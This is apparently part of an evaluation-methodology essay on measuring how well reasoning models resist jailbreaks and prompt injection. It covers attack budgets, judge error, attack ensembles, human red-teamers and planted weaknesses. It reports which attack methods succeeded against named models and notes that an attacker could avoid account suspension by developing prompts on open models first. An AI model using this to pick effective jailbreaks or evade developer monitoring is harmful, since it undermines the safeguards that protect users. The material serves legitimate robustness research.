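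The newest attack success rates are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prompt injection among the model's largest gains in agentic safety. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). In the browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Neither article separates these figures by reasoning effort. The models also differ in their training, so we can't attribute the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 to longer reasoning.

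## How to test a reasoning model that can only be queried

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a reasoning model can't compute its gradients, so they can't compare a gradient attack with a black-box one. They still need to know whether attacks fail because the model is robust or because the attacks search poorly. Five checks can help, and each serves the same purpose as a test that researchers use on image classifiers. A check marked "inference" extends the classifier test to language models and still needs testing on them.

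| Check | Classifier test it replaces | Basis | Result that counts against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attack with less reasoning or without the defense | Attacking the undefended network | Published experiments | A new search does about as well with the defense as without it |
| Plot success against the number of attempts | Adding steps, restarts or queries until accuracy stops falling | Published experiments | Success rises well above the reported figure |
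| Combine several kinds of attack, including prompts from open models and from low effort | AutoAttack | Published separately; combining them all is an inference | Any of them succeeds where the reported attack failed |
| Let people attack the model | Adaptive attacks designed by hand | Published experiments | People succeed where automated attacks failed |
| Plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it | The unit test with planted adversarial examples | Inference | None, because a miss counts against the attack |

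### Less reasoning, or no defense

A reasoning model at its lowest effort level is often the closest thing to an undefended version of it. The evaluator runs a new search at each effort level, with the same attack, budget and judge. If the attack succeeds on 60% of requests at low effort and 55% at high effort, the extra reasoning gives little protection. If the figures are 60% and 10%, either the model has become more robust or the search has become harder. The evaluator can then test the model at high effort with the prompts that worked at low effort. If they succeed often, the search at high effort was too weak.

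This transfer test also needs to measure how often a prompt works again at its original effort level, a baseline that Zaremba and colleagues did not report. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured a similar baseline in *Adaptive Adversaries*, for a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. They replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks three times on each of three models. On the model that the attack had originally beaten, 67.2% of the replays succeeded under a conservative definition of success.

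Suppose 100 prompts worked at low effort. When the same prompts are run again, 67 work at low effort and 40 work at high effort. The extra reasoning then accounts for a drop of 27 prompts instead of 60.

The same comparison works for a defense that the evaluator can switch off. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the models' instructions telling them to trust the original task over later text that contradicts it. Attacks succeeded in 110 of 270 trials without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it. In two scenarios where the attacker faked authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 trials to none, but in one where the attacker tried to extract a password, they stayed at 18 of 45. Reporting only the total would have hidden the defense's failure to reduce password extraction.

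### Success over many attempts

The main experiment on this benchmark shows how much a single attempt can miss. Each of the 21 scenarios gives the defending model a job, such as deciding whether to accept a research paper, and lets the attacker write part of the text that it reads. The attacker is another language model. It gets up to 15 rounds and sees the replies from earlier ones, while the defending model starts afresh each time. A program checks each reply for a violation. Jain and colleagues ran 315 attacks against each of three models:

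| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising after 15 rounds, so even the second column is too low to be a final estimate. (In the abstract on the conference's website, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

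On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. Without that history it succeeded in none, although it also had 15 attempts, so more attempts alone do not explain the rise in success. When the defending model remembered earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate on three scenarios fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. An outside attacker can often start a new session, so a test that runs only in one long conversation may overestimate robustness.

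For an attack that makes independent attempts, an evaluator can work out the whole curve from one large batch. Suppose the evaluator made m attempts at a request and k of them succeeded. If someone picks n of the m attempts at random, the chance that at least one of them is a success is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{m-k}{n}}{\binom{m}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick n attempts from all m, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick n from the failures alone. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the expected success rate is 3% for one attempt, 27% for ten and 88% for fifty. For ten attempts the calculation reduces to

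$$1 - \frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 0.27$$

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* uses this formula to report success rates for fewer attempts than its experiments included. A common shortcut assumes that every attempt has a 3% chance of success, which gives a 26% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 78% in fifty. The paper proves that this shortcut underestimates the chance of success on average, because the 3% is itself estimated from a limited number of attempts.

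The evaluator should apply the formula to each request separately and then average the results. Suppose two requests get 100 attempts each, with six successes on the first and none on the second. The overall rate is still 3%, but the expected success rate after fifty attempts is about 99% for the first request and 0% for the second, an average of 49%. Pooling the attempts would have given 83%. The average curve levels off at 50% here because more attempts don't help with the second request.

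The formula doesn't suit an attack that learns from earlier replies, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. For such an attack, the evaluator can record how many calls to the target the attack needed for each request, then plot the share of requests on which it succeeded against the number of calls allowed.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 black-box attacks, counting every reply from the target against the same budget, including refusals and blocked replies. The ranking of the attacks changed with the budget. TAP uses a language model to explore several lines of attack at once and drop the weak ones, while Best-of-N only makes random changes to the request. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

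Published success rates often come from different budgets, so the attack with the higher rate may simply have had more tries. He et al. measure budgets in calls to the target because every black-box attack needs them and an evaluator can count them. This measure leaves out other resources, such as calls to the attacker's own model. Chouldechova, Cooper et al. (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more broadly that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is better, rest on success rates that are not comparable or do not measure what they should.

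A curve that levels off is weaker evidence than one that keeps rising, because it may mean either that there are no further attacks to find or only that this method can't find them. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, even though every scenario had an attack that worked.

### Correcting for the judge

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so with a large enough budget, the measured success rate mostly reflects the judge's errors. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

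An evaluator can correct for this by having people label a sample of the answers that the judge counted as successes. The share that they confirm is the judge's precision, p. If the judge counted K answers to a request as successes, the chance that at least one of them is real is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With a precision of 40%, the chance of at least one real success is 40% for one positive, 78% for three and 92% for five. The table applies this calculation to the earlier example of three successes in 100 attempts.

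| Attempts | Expected success according to the judge | Expected success if 40% of positives are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 12% |
| 50 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | 100% | 78% |

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the three answers are nearly identical and the judge makes the same mistake on all of them, they provide little more evidence than one answer would, and the chance is closer to 40% than to 78%. The correction also ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. *All you need to break LLMs* therefore doesn't treat its corrected figures as a guaranteed lower bound.

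A precision of 40% is realistic. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 330 of GPT-4o-mini's answers to jailbreaks, after removing those with obvious refusal phrases. They then tested eight existing methods for judging such answers. Only 39.86% of the answers that one method counted as successes were actually successes.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the eight methods because about 78% of the answers were failed attacks. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%, and a method that found none of the successful attacks still scored 77.88%.

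Huang and colleagues' own method, JailMeter, reached 97.27%. It splits an answer into short pieces and selects those relevant to the original request. Two language model agents then check the selection for relevance and padding, and send it back for revision if necessary. A final agent judges only what remains. This helps with attacks that rewrite the request until its meaning changes, because the target may then answer without refusing but also without providing what was originally requested. Huang and colleagues wrote both the labeling standard and the method, and all the answers came from one model, so JailMeter may do less well elsewhere.

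*All you need to break LLMs* reports that automated judges overstated success by up to 213%. The 213% figure comes from one attack on one model, the untrained attacker on Circuit Breakers, where the success rate was 36.7% according to the automated judge and 11.7% according to human evaluation.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found the problem across four open models and five attacks. Four common judges did only slightly better than chance on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The test was harder than ordinary use because it included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded plain refusals. But those flagged answers determine the measured success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

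Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges often agreed on the wrong answer. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several positives for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Human labels also depend on the standard used. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful, while Huang and colleagues required a complete answer to the original request. The same judge would have a different precision under each standard.

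Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. In tests by Huang and colleagues, StrongREJECT found only 25.71% of the successful attacks. At that rate, if a model gave three harmful answers and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would miss all three about 41% of the time. Human reviewers should therefore also label a sample of the answers the judge counted as failed attacks, especially at high reasoning effort, where there may be few successes.

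Tasks with a checkable answer avoid much of this. Zaremba and colleagues used math problems in which the attacker tried to get a particular wrong number, and the benchmark by Jain and colleagues uses a program to check responses. That program can still miss a secret that the model reveals in the middle of a refusal.

### Several kinds of attack

With a closed model, the evaluator doesn't know in advance which attack will work, and the choice can change the result completely. He and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning effort, with 100 calls per request:

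| Attack | How it chooses the next prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Builds a varied archive of strategies and reuses them | 0.0% |
| TAP | Explores several lines of attack and drops the weak ones | 22.5% |
| Best-of-N | Makes random changes | 71.0% |
| ReNeLLM | Has a language model rewrite and reframe the request | 97.0% |

An evaluator who ran only Rainbow Teaming might have concluded that high reasoning effort made the model immune. One automated judge scored the attacks, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain their whole range. The results don't show how much reasoning contributed, because He and colleagues did not run the model at lower effort.

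Similar differences appear with far fewer queries. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks on Claude Haiku 5.5 with ten queries per request, and the attacks' success rates ranged from 2% to 19%.

To combine attacks, the evaluator counts a request as safe only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does for images. But combining attacks also takes more attempts. Jain and colleagues report that three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, with three times the budget. The combined counts of 25, 30 and 53 equal the total number of successes against each target model, so no two successful inputs were exact duplicates. This is only weak evidence that the attackers found different weaknesses. A fairer test would give the best attacker the same total budget as the three together.

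The set should also include prompts from other models, because a direct search can fail where a transferred attack works. How well attacks transfer depends on the source model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on a different model, only 11.8% of all trials succeeded. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had worked on Gemini also worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Gemini was the easiest of the three models to attack, so a prompt didn't have to be very strong to succeed against it. Prompts found at low reasoning effort may be weak for the same reason, so their failure at high effort is little evidence of robustness.

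### Human attackers

The evaluator should also recruit human attackers, because automated ones have limits. Jain and colleagues note that their automated attackers are safety-trained language models, which refuse to try some strategies. People can try those strategies, and they can change approach when they see why an attack failed. They play the same role as the researchers who design adaptive attacks on image classifiers by hand.

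A useful human test records failed attempts as well as successes, because a report that nobody succeeded means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 3% chance of working, 100 people who try once each will produce at least one success 95% of the time, but ten people will do so only 26% of the time. To measure the effect of reasoning, the evaluator can assign the effort level at random and hide it from the attackers, as Zaremba and colleagues did. If people break requests on which every automated attack failed, the automated result overstated the model's robustness.

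### A planted weakness

When every attack fails, the evaluator needs evidence that the attacks could have succeeded. For image classifiers, Zimmermann and colleagues changed the last layer to guarantee that an adversarial example existed nearby. An outsider can't change a closed model this way, but many services let customers write instructions that the model follows in every conversation.

The evaluator could use these to tell the model to keep a harmless code word secret unless a message meets a hidden condition. The attack has to obtain the code word without knowing the condition. A program can check for the word, so the result doesn't depend on a judge.

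The weakness must be hard enough to find that random prompts rarely trigger it, or the test will be too easy. The attacker should also be able to tell when a prompt comes closer to triggering it. If every near miss produces the same refusal, even a good attack has no feedback to guide it, and its failure is little evidence of how it would do on a model whose responses reveal more.

The test would be most useful if run at several effort levels. Suppose the evaluator plants 20 weaknesses and confirms that entering the right message directly triggers each one at both low and high effort. If the attack finds 19 at low effort and 8 at high effort, longer reasoning has made the search harder without removing the weaknesses. The same effect might then explain a fall in the attack's success on harmful requests. If the attack finds 19 at both levels, that explanation becomes less likely.

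Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a secret in the instructions may be easier to extract than harmful help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Developers can train more realistic weaknesses into a model, as the organizers of the 2024 competition did with secret strings in Llama 2. Evaluators can also use cases that people have already broken, since a working attack exists for each of them.

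### Limits on outside testing

An outside evaluator may be unable to run these checks properly. Many services don't return token probabilities or show the model's full reasoning, which rules out some searches and leaves others with only a judge's score to guide them. The evaluator may also be unable to reduce the model's reasoning or switch off a detector.

The model can change during a study. Schwinn and colleagues excluded closed models from their study partly because developers update or withdraw them without notice. A study by He and colleagues used dated versions of OpenAI's models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it had to use whichever version their provider served at the time. An evaluator can check for changes by sending the same prompts several times at both the start and the end of the study. If the prompts' success rate falls sharply, comparing an early attack with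 a late one is no longer fair.

Cost limits how many attacks and attempts an evaluator can run. *All you need to break LLMs* compares IHO with only two other attacks on the commercial model GLM-5.3-Flash, because queries were expensive and people had to check the results. Reasoning models cost more to query because they produce more text each time. He et al. let these models generate up to 3,072 tokens per call, three times the limit for other models.

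Developers may also suspend evaluators' accounts. *All you need to break LLMs* reports that OpenAI suspended the IHO team's account despite a research access grant, and that the team then also avoided Anthropic's models. Schwinn and colleagues also faced frequent suspensions when they submitted harmful text for judging, and they warn that interrupted runs can bias results. For example, if the most harmful requests trigger a suspension soonest, the completed part of the study will contain too few of them.

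An account suspension can obstruct an attacker, and a developer may reasonably count it as part of a service's protection. But it is evidence about the developer's monitoring, not about whether the model would have refused the next prompt. An attacker might also avoid suspension by finding a working prompt on an open model and then sending only a few queries to the closed one. To measure the model itself, an evaluator needs an account that the developer has agreed not to block, just as an evaluator of an image classifier has to switch off a detector that flags similar queries.

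An interrupted test can establish little. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 attempts at a request and loses access after 40, all of which failed. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of up to 7.2% per attempt would produce 40 failures in a row at least 5% of the time. At a 7.2% rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. The 960 attempts that never took place are missing data. Counting them as failures would mean reporting a success rate of 0% in 1,000 attempts, even though one of the next few dozen might have succeeded.
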